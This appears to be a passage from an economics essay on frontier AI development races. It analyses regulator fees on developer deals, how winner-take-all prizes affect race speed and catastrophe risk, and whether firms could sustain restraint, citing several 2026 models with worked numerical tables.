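1. A regulator finds pairs of developers that could gain by sharing chips, data or designs.
2. It charges each pair a fee equal to the harm their deal does by speeding up the race.
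3. It spends the fees on safety research.

Suppose two developers are each worth 100, and a deal would raise the value of each by 10 percent, for a joint gain of 20. Arranging the deal themselves would cost them 15 in searching, negotiating and checking. The regulator can do this work for less. The developers will pay the regulator to arrange the deal if its fee is less than both the 20 they would gain and the 15 they would spend on a direct deal.

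The formula for the fee is

fee = λe^(−λτ) × D × 2(k − 1)/μ,

where D is the loss from a disaster, λ is how fast safety research progresses, τ is how long it lasts before deployment, k is the factor by which the deal multiplies the developers' value, and μ is the rate at which that value is growing. In the table, λ is 0.5 a year, τ is two years, k is 1.1 and μ is 20 percent a year.

| Loss from a disaster | Fee | Joint gain through the regulator | Joint gain from a direct deal | Developers' choice |
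|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.2 | 10.8 | 5 | Use the regulator |
| 100 | 18.4 | 1.6 | 5 | Deal directly |
| 200 | 36.8 | −16.8 | 5 | Deal directly |

In a real catastrophe, outsiders could lose far more than one developer is worth. A fee that covered their losses would drive developers into direct deals, which speed up the race and raise no money for safety. Kapelko assumes that direct deals are too costly to be worthwhile, but the stated condition requires only that they cost more than some fraction of the gain. If direct deals really are too costly, a high fee stops the harmful deal altogether, which protects outsiders but leaves the regulator without money for research.

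The regulator also makes direct deals easier by introducing the developers to each other. Kapelko proposes banning any developer caught avoiding the fee. In the first row of the table, avoiding it once saves each developer 4.6, while each future deal through the regulator is worth 5.4. With one deal expected each year, the ban is enough to deter avoidance if a dollar next year is worth at least 46 cents today. This calculation assumes that banned developers make no further deals. If two that have already worked together can continue directly for less than the fee, they lose only their deals with others.

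The scheme can also fail if the research it pays for makes AI more capable as well as safer. Kapelko proves that when this leakage into capabilities exceeds a critical level, no number of deals can make safety research progress fast enough. In a stricter version of the model, any leakage makes a very large number of deals harmful. The regulator would have to measure how much each project contributes to capabilities, and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

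### Is the race really winner-take-all?

All these results depend on how much a developer gains by being first. In Kapelko's version of the suicide region, suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 90 percent chance of being safe. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the region exists no matter how small the loss from a disaster is. If the loser gets 10 percent of the prize, the region exists only if the loss from a disaster exceeds 12.5. If the loser gets 40 percent, that threshold rises to 200.

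Latecomers probably still earn something in real AI markets, because customers can switch to a better model that arrives later. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race among three developers and varies how much an early lead matters. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for research that makes its AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

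| How much speed affects who wins the prize | Effect of a one-year lead on the odds against a rival | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | None | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | Multiplied by 1.6 | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | Multiplied by 2.5 | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | Multiplied by 6 | 15 months | 81% |

A common limit on research, chosen to maximise the developers' joint payoff, would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. The 75 percent figure is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so we can't use the table to estimate how dangerous a real race would be. But the table shows that a less decisive prize can slow a race considerably, and that even a moderate advantage from speed can leave the race much faster than the developers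 would jointly choose.

Gan also finds that when developers are required to do more safety work, they offset part of the benefit by doing more capability research. If every developer has to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. But developers also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power, leaving none for customers.

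Developers might also slow down without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn continuing profits instead of competing for a single prize, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. Suppose their profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and by 5 percent if they advance only as fast as safety research allows. Two equally advanced firms then do better by holding back if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 5 percent a year. When the risk is high enough, holding back is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. At intermediate levels of risk both are equilibria, so the firms could still end up racing.

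This kind of restraint depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The firms also consider only their own lost profits, so any protection for outsiders is incidental. At a risk equivalent to 3 percent a year, the firms in this example would earn more by racing, however much a disaster would harm everyone else.

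### What outsiders gain from speed

Faster development can also help outsiders, for example through better medicines or cheaper services. Suppose that in the original auction, a win by A or B would give the public benefits worth 6. The total would then be 6, compared with 4 if C won, so the ordinary auction would pick the right kind of winner. If a win by A or B instead exposed the public to an expected loss of 6, the total would be −6. The developers would bid 10 in both cases, so we can't tell from the price of the chips which case is real.

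Customers value both better models and enough chips to run them, so slowing capability research hurts them, but that research also uses chips that could serve them now. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. In its model, taking it from capability research sacrifices less value once that research uses more than 64 percent of a developer's computing power. One leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures, taking the chips from capability research would sacrifice less value.
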